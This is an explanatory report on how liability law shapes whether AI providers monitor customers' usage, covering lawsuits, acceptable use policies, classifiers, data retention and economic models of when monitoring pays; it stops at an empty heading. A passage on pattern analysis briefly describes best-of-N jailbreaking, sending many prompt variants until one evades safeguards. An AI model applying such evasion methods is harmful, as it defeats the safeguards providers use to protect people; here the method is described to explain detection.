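# How liability exposure pushes AI providers toward monitoring their customers' usage

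## Who can be held liable for harm done with AI, and what providers can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Some people use those models to hurt others, and some models malfunction in ways that hurt people. A company that may have to pay for the harm has a reason to monitor how people use its models. It can also have a reason not to, because under some legal rules a company is liable only for wrongdoing it knew about. Monitoring also exposes sensitive information, since prompts contain medical questions, trade secrets and drafts of legal advice. Some businesses want to run models on their own machines, where no outsider can see the traffic. Besides limiting liability, providers monitor for reasons of safety policy, security, reputation and regulation, and an outsider often cannot tell which of these reasons led to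 a given decision.

In this report, a provider is a company that develops a model or sells access to it. A customer is a business or developer that buys access and builds something with the model. An end user is the person who types the prompt, and may be the customer's employee, the customer's client or an ordinary consumer. Usage monitoring means examining prompts, outputs, account data and traffic patterns, using software or human reviewers, to find misuse or malfunction.

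### From the provider to the injured person

Suppose a provider sells a small company access to its model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The company builds an app that gives household advice. A subscriber uses the app to plan how to poison their spouse, who survives and wants compensation.

The subscriber is the obvious defendant, since poisoning someone is a deliberate wrong whatever tool helped plan it. But the subscriber may be in prison or have no money. The spouse could then turn to the app company and argue that it designed the app carelessly, since it chose the app's purpose, wrote the model's standing instructions and dealt with the subscriber directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), cited in Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a policy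 that its chatbot had made up. That precedent helps the spouse only modestly, because the person harmed was the airline's own customer and nobody had committed a crime.

The provider is furthest from the poisoning and probably has the most money. A real suit of this kind began in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine causes of action. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. His wife allegedly used ChatGPT itself, so the case involves no app company between her and OpenAI.

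Gates needs no contract with OpenAI to bring a claim. The legal publication Lawfare explains that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Contracts matter more afterwards, when the defendants argue among themselves. According to Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, the injured person usually sues whoever used the AI tool, and that party then considers its own claim against the developer.

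How a court would divide liability is unsettled. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes an approach based on the older law on suppliers of raw materials and components. Courts would consider each firm's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, how far a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how much each firm contributed to the harm. In the poisoning example, these factors don't all point to the same firm. The provider knows far more about the model, while the app company knows what the app is for and who subscribes to it. What each firm should have foreseen depends partly on what it could see.

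Under EU law, a customer that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer, and the EU's AI Act gives deployers their own duties. According to Agent Liability EU, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

### The kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A provider might be negligent if it kept serving an account after repeated, clear signs that the account holder was planning an attack. The claimant has to show that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. OpenAI has contested that it owed a duty in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing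 that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. If a defective heater burns down a house, the manufacturer pays even if its quality checks were excellent. The claimant still has to prove the defect and the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts AI systems under strict liability and eases the claimant's burden of proof, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American claimants often plead both strict liability and negligence. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes three suits that the group Tech Justice Law filed against OpenAI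 in San Francisco. The claims include product liability, negligence, wrongful death and invasion of privacy. If the court decides that a chatbot is not a "product", the negligence claim can still proceed.

Legal scholars disagree about which theory of liability should dominate. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for governing model developers, though the literature has mostly preferred the alternatives. Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. But Ramakrishnan would change the doctrine to let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect.

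Knowledge-based liability arises only if the firm knew of the wrongdoing or had clear warning of it. For instance, a web host that stores an illegal file for a stranger may not be liable until someone tells it about the file. The contents of a provider's logs and inboxes can therefore decide the case, because they are evidence of what it knew.

A firm can also be liable for someone else's acts. An employer is liable when its driver runs someone over while making deliveries, even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. Some scholars would treat a model as something like an employee of the company behind it. Ramakrishnan considers this approach but prefers negligence.

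Unlike damages, regulatory penalties go to the state rather than the victim. A company that breaches the AI Act can be fined, and Agent Liability EU points out that the same incident can also lead to a damages award.

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, included one in its early terms. It told users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property, at a cost to the company, that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, found the clause when they examined the terms of 13 AI services in early 2023. Ten of the 13 made the user responsible if an output infringed copyright, and the study records no answer for the other three. Such terms settle whether the provider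 or the user bears the loss, but an outsider can still sue the provider, which can recover little from a user with no assets.

### What providers forbid

To look for misuse, a provider first has to define it. It does this in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that it makes binding by writing it into its terms of service or into the model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and that of the start-up Writer 14. Twenty-six of the 30 developers explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and the same number banned harassment and abuse, but only seven mentioned weapons by name. (A policy that lacked the word could still catch a weapon-maker under a broader clause, such as a ban on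 illegal activity.)

The policy gives the provider the right to limit how many requests a user can send, or to close the account. It gives an injured third party no such right, though the victim's lawyer may well cite it as evidence that the provider foresaw the danger. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and that enforcement is difficult in practice. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

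### How monitoring works, step by step

Enforcement starts with checks on the account, before anyone sends a prompt. Microsoft lets any customer of Azure, its cloud service, use most of the models it sells there without registering. Customers have to apply to use a restricted model, switch off Microsoft's content filters or change its monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise require approval before they agree to store less data. Providers therefore check customers more closely when they will see less of those customers' traffic.

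Each request then passes through a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories of harm. Microsoft's classifiers examine both the prompt and the output and give each a severity level, and the service can immediately block content above a threshold. A flag is a signal that an interaction or account may involve misuse. A classifier that examines one request at a time may be unable to distinguish misuse from an innocent question. The subscriber in the example might ask which garden chemicals are dangerous to swallow, and a worried parent would ask the same thing.

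Providers need a record of how customers use their models, so they store logs. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts and responses as well as data derived from them, such as classifier results.

Once a provider has records of usage, it can look for patterns in them. Microsoft scores a customer's usage by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, raise the score. Some misuse is visible only when a provider examines many requests, sessions or accounts together, which is called cross-session detection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. It also mentions espionage and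 data-extortion campaigns.

In the ordinary API arrangement, however, pattern analysis can't tell one end user from another. Azure's abuse monitoring analyzes traffic at the level of the customer's resource (the customer's own installation of the service), so the app company's subscribers all appear as one stream. Microsoft offers a separate tool that ranks end users by how abusive they seem, but it can run the tool only if the customer attaches an end-user identifier to each request.

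On Azure, another AI model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material first. Employees review material when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. They work from secured computers, need a manager's approval for each period of access, and can open only material that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. For models that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

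If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails its customer, the app company, which has to work out for itself which subscriber was responsible. The company normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but it can lose its access if the abuse is severe or repeated.

The last possible step is a referral, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority. American law requires providers to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* acknowledges.

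### How long providers keep the data

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some features store data separately. For example, a conversation that a developer saves through OpenAI's conversations feature stays until the developer deletes it.

Anthropic's documents give slightly different accounts of how long it keeps API data by default. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and features that store data by design. *API and data retention*, the newer guide for developers, says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except content sent to its strongest models. The same guide also uses "standard data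 retention" as the name of a 30-day setting, so a customer would be wise to assume that Anthropic may hold its prompts for up to 30 days. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

The 30-day retention period often quoted for Azure is harder to confirm. A forum user noticed that Microsoft had removed the figure from its documentation and asked whether it still applied. A Microsoft employee replied in February 2025 that the company kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Microsoft's later account of how it handles Azure data gives no number.

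Customers with sensitive data can ask for less monitoring. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring, but only to customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. For these customers, Microsoft stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring and stops human review. Automated review can continue while the service processes each request. If this review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Customers can verify the change in their Azure account, where "ContentLogging" is set to "false".

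OpenAI has a similar option, also called Modified Abuse Monitoring, and a stricter one called zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep customer content out of the abuse logs, and ZDR also overrides developers' setting for storing responses. In return, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any legally required moderation and reporting, so the app company would do the monitoring. OpenAI also offers a form of ZDR with automated safety checks in which the customer holds the stored data.

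Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, so it can still count how often a ZDR customer triggers them, even when it no longer has the text. It may also keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, as it does for other customers. Anthropic offers ZDR for its strongest models only when it expressly authorises it for a customer.

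### What the provider can see in each arrangement

Sometimes the cloud provider, rather than the company that built the model, does the monitoring. When a customer uses OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft runs them and OpenAI never receives the prompts. Anthropic's arrangements vary by cloud. Amazon handles the data when customers use Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon's Bedrock service, but Anthropic handles it when they use Microsoft's Foundry. Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic.

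In on-premise deployment, the model runs on hardware that the customer controls, so the provider cannot see how it is used unless the customer agrees to share data. Klyman notes that the German developer Aleph Alpha supplied its models to customers this way. Developers of open-weight models have even less access to usage data, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman examined released their main models openly. These developers set use restrictions in the licence (more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried the one Meta wrote for Llama 2), but they receive no logs of how the models are used.

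| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Prompts, outputs, account details and chat history. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, chats leave its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them, unless flagged | What the person does outside the app |
| Ordinary API | Prompts, outputs and traffic for the customer's account, typically for up to 30 days and longer if flagged | Which end user wrote a prompt, unless the customer sends an identifier |
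| Cloud reseller | Depends on the contract. On Azure, Microsoft can monitor use of OpenAI's models; on Bedrock, Amazon handles the data for Claude | For a developer whose reseller handles the data, the prompts and outputs |
| ZDR | Each request while the model processes it; at Anthropic, classifier results and flagged content afterwards | The text of earlier unflagged requests, which hampers cross-session detection |
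| On-premise deployment | Who bought the model, plus any reports or logs the customer agrees to send | Prompts, outputs and end users |
| Open-weight model | Public evidence of use, such as modified versions that people post online | Prompts, outputs, end users and most of the businesses running the model |

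## The case that liability should make providers monitor

A provider that runs its own model can examine prompts as they arrive and close an account that looks dangerous. The poisoned spouse could do neither, and probably didn't know the app existed. People who want courts to hold providers liable base their argument on that difference. They draw mostly on the economics of accident law, where the main point of making someone pay is to give them a reason to prevent the next accident.

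### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident costs should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident for the least money. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace the inquiry into fault with simple strict-liability rules, to minimise the combined cost of injuries, avoiding them, spreading the losses and running the legal system. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* similarly argues that manufacturers should pay for crashes involving any car on public roads, including those with a human driver, because manufacturers are best placed to reduce the costs and insure against them.

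Under a literal reading of Calabresi's test, liability falls on the subscriber, who could have prevented the poisoning without spending anything, by not committing it. Anyone who argues for holding a company liable has to explain why suing the subscriber isn't enough.

Shavell (1986) gives the standard explanation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person is judgment proof if they can't pay the full damages a court orders. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one, because they would lose $30,000 either way. They therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full. The threat of damages has no effect on someone with no assets.

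Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, criminal punishment, and extending liability to someone connected with the injurer, as the law already does with employers. Extending liability reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large AI provider has the assets but only partial control. It can refuse to answer the subscriber, but it can't stop the subscriber from using a rival's model or a library. Poisoners also face prison already, so the provider's liability adds deterrence mainly where prison fails to deter or the police can't find the culprit, which is more likely with an anonymous fraudster overseas than with a spouse.

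Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied third parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts may stop a fraud without catching or punishing anyone. An AI provider that refuses a request or closes a customer's account is in a similar position. Kraakman warned that enlisting such gatekeepers raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other way of enforcing the law. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators already require large firms to reserve a right to inspect the businesses they deal with and to punish violations. Van Loo cautions that a badly designed scheme gives those firms power that nobody oversees.

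Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, apply these ideas to online platforms such as Amazon and Facebook. Many of the people who do harm through a platform are judgment proof, and many of the victims never use it, so the platform loses no business when they are hurt, yet it earns money from the wrongdoers' activity. Spier and Van Loo add that automated monitoring has made prevention feasible, which weakens the old excuse that a platform could not check everything. They would let lawmakers' long-standing worry about discouraging innovation influence the size of damages and the choice between fault-based and strict liability, but they don't accept it as a reason for immunity. They take no position on how much weight free speech or fairness should have against these economic considerations.

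### Monitoring as a form of care

In Shavell's model, care is anything costly that makes an accident less likely, and the efficient amount of care minimises the sum of its cost and the expected harm. Monitoring counts as care. Suppose people misuse a provider's model to cause ten harms a year, each costing the victims $5m. If monitoring costs the provider $8m a year and prevents four of those harms, it saves the victims $20m, a net gain to society of $12m a year.

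Whether monitoring saves the provider money depends on *s*, the share of the harm the provider has to pay for. Monitoring costs $8m and reduces the provider's bill by *s* × $20m, so the provider monitors if *s* is above 0.4. A provider that expects to pay for a quarter of the harm would spend $8m to save $5m.

In practice *s* could easily be low, because some victims never learn that the wrongdoer used a model and others can't prove that the model's answer made any difference. A start-up may itself be judgment proof, in which case its *s* is limited by what it owns, however much liability the law imposes.

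This calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell shows that negligence can give a sharper incentive, because a party that takes proper care pays nothing at all. If a court accepts monitoring as proper care, a provider that monitors owes nothing for the six harms that still happen. One that doesn't monitor may owe its share of all ten, so it would monitor whenever *s* × $50m exceeds $8m, or *s* is above 0.16. (If the court makes victims prove that monitoring would have prevented their particular injury, only four of the ten can win, and the threshold goes back to 0.4.)

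The disadvantage of negligence is that a court has to know what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Under the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here the court would have to compare $8m with $20m, and it may have no good estimate of either. Under strict liability, the provider makes the comparison using its own data, with its own money at stake. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that a strict-liability test is better than Hand's. *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that American law on defective products falls between the two approaches. Since 1998, influential guidance for judges has called for weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

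### Hua and Spier's model of screening

The example above treats misuse as a fixed quantity. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a model in which the platform also decides what to charge and how hard to look for wrongdoers. The platform connects firms, some safe and some harmful, with users they may injure. For an AI provider, the firms are the account holders and the users are the potential victims. Account holders know which type they are, but the platform doesn't. It announces a price and a level of auditing, the account holders decide whether to join, and the platform blocks the harmful ones that its audits detect. Victims of the harmful account holders that the audits miss can then sue.

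To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each harm costs $1,000. A harmful account has a 10% chance of causing one and a safe account a 1% chance, so the expected harms are $100 and $10. The harmful account holder gains $70 from access and the safe one gains $50. Harmful access therefore produces a net loss of $30, while safe access produces a net gain of $40.

If harmful account holders are judgment proof and pay nothing, the platform can't use its price to drive them out. It charges $50, the most that a safe account holder will pay. The harmful ones pay it happily and keep $20. Any higher price would lose the safe accounts first. That leaves auditing, and how much the platform does depends on what it has to pay for each harm:

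| Platform's liability per $1,000 harm | What it makes on each harmful account | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gains $50 | None |
| $500 | Breaks even | None |
| $800 | Loses $30, the same as society | The efficient amount |
| $1,000 | Loses $50 | Too much |

Full liability produces too much auditing because the platform ignores the $20 that a blocked account holder would have gained, which Hua and Spier count as part of social welfare. Counting that gain is reasonable for a careless merchant but odd for a poisoner. If the wrongdoer's $20 is excluded, the loss to everyone else is $50 per harmful account, and full liability gives the platform exactly the right incentive.

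A higher price drives out harmful account holders before safe ones if the harmful ones can pay enough in damages for the harm they cause. The threshold is the difference between the two types' gains divided by the difference between their chances of causing harm, here $20 ÷ 0.09, or about $222 per harm. Above this amount, harmful account holders value access less than safe ones do. The platform may still prefer to keep the harmful ones as paying customers, but liability can give it a reason to exclude them. If they can pay in full, victims can sue them and the platform need not be liable.

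Hua and Spier also consider potential victims who can refuse to deal with the harmful party, as shoppers can. If shoppers can see how carefully the platform audits, and take all the harm into account, they pay less on a careless platform. That gives the platform enough reason to audit, and liability may only make it audit too much. But if shoppers can't see the auditing, liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly. Chatbot users can choose between providers, though they know little about how each one monitors. The poisoned spouse had no such choice, so no provider would have lost the spouse's business by being careless.

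The basic model assumes that the platform never blocks a safe account by mistake. In an extension, Hua and Spier find that mistakes weaken the platform's incentive to audit, because it loses the revenue from innocent accounts, and that the best level of liability is at least as high as in the basic model. This result may not carry over well to AI, because a business that had built its product on one provider's API would lose a great deal if the provider blocked it by mistake. In the basic model, safe account holders lose nothing when they are blocked, because the price equals the full value they get from access.

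### Costs that the provider doesn't bear

Hua and Spier's model doesn't include lost privacy, but by the same logic, a liable firm monitors too much when monitoring hurts people whose losses it can ignore. In the earlier example, a provider can spend $8m to prevent $20m of harm. Now assume that monitoring also costs users $15m in lost privacy. Some of them stop asking about an illness, for example, and others pay for a less capable tool that nobody monitors. Monitoring then costs $23m in total, more than the $20m of harm it prevents. A fully liable provider still monitors, because it compares the $20m only with its own $8m.

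The provider would stop monitoring only if customers could see it and, by demanding lower prices or leaving, make the provider bear more than $12m of their $15m privacy loss. This is hard when the terms of service are vague, and even harder for an app's subscribers, who may not know whose model the app uses.

Lawmakers could instead reduce the provider's share of the harm below 0.4, which would end the monitoring. But this would also weaken the provider's incentive to take precautions that don't reduce users' privacy, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Lost privacy is easier to account for under Calabresi's own test, because it is a cost of avoiding accidents no matter who bears it. Once it is included, the provider may no longer be the cheapest cost avoider.

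### Dividing liability between provider and customer

The law could also make the app company, which is the provider's customer, pay for part of the harm. Suppose monitoring would prevent $20m of harm, of which the provider would otherwise pay 30% and a single customer 70%. The provider would save only $6m by monitoring, which isn't enough to justify the expense. But the customer would save $14m, so it could pay the provider $8m to monitor and still be better off. When the two can make a deal like this, the legal split matters less than it seems. If thousands of customers are each responsible for a small share of the harm, however, they may never reach such a deal with the provider.

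The standard theorem holds that it makes no difference how a regulator divides penalties among the people who caused an accident. Pommey (2026) studies firms in which the people responsible for preventing accidents may be judgment proof, meaning they can't afford their penalties, and shows that the division then matters. The model isn't about AI, but it gives a reason for caution about leaving liability with a small app company and relying on contracts to redistribute it.

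De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled how liability is divided between an AI developer and an operator when the AI malfunctions, rather than when someone misuses it. The developer can invest in making its model more accurate, but outsiders can't observe how much it invests. The operator, such as an architect designing a bridge with the model's help, can spend resources checking the output and will catch some of the errors. If the operator is liable for harm to others, it has the right incentives to check the output and to decide whether to go ahead with the design, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but weakens the operator's reason to check.

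De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when checking is critical and liability leads the operator to do it. Once models are accurate enough not to need checking, the developer should be liable. They also examine a rule that makes the developer pay unless the operator failed to check. With that rule as an alternative, operator liability is best in even fewer situations, although courts would need evidence of what the operator did to apply it.

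The developer in this model never monitors its customers, but the result still counts against putting all liability on the provider. An app company that expects the provider to pay has less reason to investigate its own subscribers, and it may be the only party that knows who they are.

### How closeness to the customer creates duties

In *Proximity-Driven Liability*, Smith (2013) argued that a company's ability to see and control how its products are used itself enlarges its legal duties. Smith uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and how they are used. The main example is the connected car. American product law developed when manufacturers lost track of cars after selling them, and a leading summary of that law calls the task of warning past buyers "daunting". A manufacturer that can send a message to every dashboard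 would struggle to make that argument.

Smith expects closer contact between companies and their users to strengthen several kinds of claims. A company that learns of a new danger and can reach its users may have to warn them. If the company can also change the product remotely, it may have to fix the product, though many courts have been reluctant to require this.

The legal claim closest to AI misuse is negligent enabling, or carelessly giving someone the means to hurt a third person. Lending a car to a known drunk is the classic case. Smith cites a Tennessee decision that a petrol station owed a duty of care to people injured by a visibly intoxicated driver after its employees had sold the driver fuel. A seller's responsibility usually ends with an outright sale because the seller no longer controls the product. It continues under a subscription because the company can still cut off the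 service. An AI provider has more control over a model accessed through an API than a carmaker has over an internet-connected car, because the provider's own computers carry out every request.

It is unsettled whether a company "knows" something when the evidence is scattered across its databases and no employee has connected it. Smith imagines a card company that approves a fuel purchase ten minutes after the same customer spent $60 in a tavern. The customer has been making regular payments to an alcohol abuse centre, has entered the wrong ZIP code three times and is posting incoherent messages about driving on an account the company follows. A person who saw all this would conclude that the customer was driving drunk. An AI provider would face the same uncertainty if its logs contained a subscriber's questions about poison, spread over several weeks.

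Smith then argues that liability can in turn push companies even closer to their customers, because companies dislike uncertain liability and closeness is one way to manage it. A manufacturer might lease its products so it can take them back, as General Motors did with an early electric car. A carmaker could sell automated driving by subscription, restrict it to certain routes and adjust the price as it learned how the cars performed. Or it could deal only with large fleet operators, which would train the drivers and perhaps indemnify the manufacturer. Each arrangement gives the company more information or control, which may create new duties and so more reason to collect information. Smith calls this a spiral, but offers it as a possibility and doesn't measure it. A company might equally decide to learn less, since whatever it learns could increase its liability.

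### What a provider could look for

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, worked out what this kind of monitoring might involve before chatbots were widespread. The services they had in mind did one job each, such as recognising objects or translating text. They used facial recognition as their main example and proposed several warning signs:

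| Pattern in a customer's usage | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| A high rate of face-detection requests | Surveillance of a population |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a crowd |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population |
| Repeated attempts to identify the same person in images from different settings | Tracking of an individual |
| Objects such as placards, especially alongside faces | Screening of a protest |

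These indicators catch only the dangers a provider has anticipated. To catch others, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing a customer's usage with its own past usage and with that of other customers. A company that suddenly starts using face recognition far more than before, or combines it with a new service, might deserve a closer look. They also wanted providers to look for coordinated attempts, possibly across several accounts, to extract a model's training data. Providers already have some of the information they need, because they count requests in order to charge for them.

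Javadi and colleagues put reputation first among the reasons to monitor, because no provider wants to be associated with a notorious application. They also mention enforcing terms of service and protecting valuable models from theft. They treat liability mostly as a reason to hesitate about monitoring.

### Whether a provider can judge context

Critics of provider liability can object that a general-purpose provider doesn't know enough to be the cheapest cost avoider. In Javadi and colleagues' own examples, one customer might use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse and another to support video surveillance. A large volume of face images could come from a police force watching a march or from a company sorting people's holiday photographs. Only the customer knows which, because the provider sees just the images.

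Supporters can answer that the provider doesn't have to decide alone, because the customer can supply the context. Javadi and colleagues treat a suspicious pattern as grounds for investigation, never as proof, and the next step is to ask the customer, as Microsoft does on Azure. The photograph company can explain its usage in one email, while a customer running covert surveillance has to lie or leave. A provider could also ask customers to describe their intended use before they start, so that it has something to compare the traffic with.

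Hua and Spier argue that liability is justified even if screening does not work at all, because a liable platform would raise its price and so deter some wrongdoers. This works only when wrongdoers value access less than everyone else does. Someone planning a murder is unlikely to be deterred by a few extra dollars a month, so a provider that could not recognise misuse would pass the cost of liability on to its honest customers and prevent very little misuse.

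The reply to the objection is most convincing for large-scale misuse, which leaves a pattern in the traffic and has an identifiable business behind it. It is weaker for the household-advice app, where a poisoner's few questions can look like a worried parent's. The app company can't supply the missing context, because it doesn't know what the subscriber intends either.

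## The case that liability can discourage monitoring

Monitoring can reduce a provider's liability by preventing harm, but it also creates records that an injured person's lawyer can use in court. In a poisoning case, a log might show that the poisoner consulted the provider's model, what the model answered, and that a classifier flagged the conversation three days before the poisoning. Without the log, the plaintiff might never learn that a model was involved. A provider that expects monitoring to reveal more harm than it prevents can save money by not monitoring.

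### Arlen's argument

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees. American law holds a company responsible for many crimes its employees commit at work, even when they break company rules. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why even a large penalty might not make a company police its staff. Their example is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. The recordings deter some brokers, but they also help prosecutors prove the frauds that other brokers commit anyway, and the firm has to pay for those.

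In their numerical example, five employees break the law when nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring reduces the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. The firm would then expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it chooses not to monitor. A bigger fine discourages monitoring further, because the extra half fine is larger. Hamdani and Klement show that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might also discourage monitoring. One such firm, the accountants Arthur Andersen, collapsed after a conviction.

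A firm may have to disclose what it finds. Prosecutors can subpoena its records, and an American company has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose own trading records and taped calls gave the government evidence against it. People who sue an AI provider can also demand its logs during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

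The argument applies only to precautions that make the firm easier to prosecute. A locked cabinet prevents theft without doing so, and ordinary strict liability therefore encourages firms to install one. Training a model to refuse questions about poisoning is similar. Storing prompts for 30 days and having employees review suspicious accounts is more like recording phone calls, because it can create evidence against the firm. Liability could therefore lead a provider to block more requests but keep fewer records. That would particularly weaken cross-session detection, which depends on stored traffic.

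Arlen and Kraakman also point out that monitoring deters people only if they believe it is happening. Suppose the firm announces that it will monitor, and only three employees break the law as a result. Monitoring them would raise the firm's expected fines from 0.6 to 1.5, so the firm does better if it announces monitoring but doesn't carry it out. Employees who understand this won't believe the announcement. Similarly, chatbot users can't see whether anyone reviews flagged conversations.

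An AI provider differs from an employer in two ways. The law doesn't automatically make it responsible for its customers' crimes, and it can block a dangerous request as it arrives, so its monitoring can prevent harm even if it deters nobody. Being able to block requests makes monitoring more valuable to a provider than to the firm in the example, but whether that is enough to make the provider monitor depends on the liability rule.

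### The same provider under different rules

In the earlier example, people misuse a provider's model to cause ten harms a year, each costing the victims $5m. Monitoring costs $8m and stops four of the harms.

Suppose first that the law makes the provider pay only for harm it had clear warning of. Its monitoring flags six of the ten cases. The provider stops four of them but lets two go ahead, perhaps because a reviewer thought the account was harmless or because the user came back under another name. It pays $10m for those two harms and $8m for monitoring, a total of $18m. Without monitoring, it would have had no warning and would owe nothing. Better reviewers wouldn't change its choice, since even if they stopped all six cases, the provider would still spend $8m on monitoring, compared with nothing if it didn't monitor.

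A court can weaken the incentive not to monitor by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the claimant then has to show that the provider suspected something and chose not to find out. It is much easier to prove that a provider flagged an account. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, OpenAI had flagged the mass shooter's account months before the attack. Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling penalised one for moderating its users' posts. Congress responded with Section 230.

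Now suppose the provider is strictly liable and victims can trace every harm to its model. It pays $50m if it doesn't monitor and $38m if it does ($30m for the six remaining harms plus $8m for monitoring), so it monitors.

However, victims rarely trace every harm. Suppose they can trace 30% without the provider's logs and 80% with them. A provider that doesn't monitor expects to pay 30% of $50m, which is $15m. One that monitors expects to pay 80% of $30m, which is $24m, plus $8m for monitoring, for a total of $32m. The provider that monitors therefore pays $17m more a year. If a legislature doubled the damages, the gap would grow to $26m.

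Even if logs had no effect on tracing, the provider wouldn't monitor, because 30% is below the 40% share of the harm at which monitoring starts to save it money. To isolate the effect Arlen described, suppose victims can trace half the harms without logs. A provider that doesn't monitor then pays $25m. Monitoring would lower its total to $23m if tracing stayed at 50%, but raises it to $32m if tracing rises to 80%. If logs raise tracing to 80%, the provider monitors only if victims could already trace more than 64% of the harms without them.

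These percentages are invented, and real ones probably vary with the product. When someone plans a crime in a consumer chatbot, the police may find the conversation on the suspect's phone, in which case the provider's monitoring adds little to what a victim can prove. But when the crime involves an app built on an API, the victim may not know whose model the app uses. Providers also keep some logs for other reasons, such as security, and claimants can demand those whether or not anyone has examined them, so the extra exposure from monitoring comes mostly from flags and reviewers' notes, which show what the provider knew.

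### Ramakrishnan's warning about AI developers

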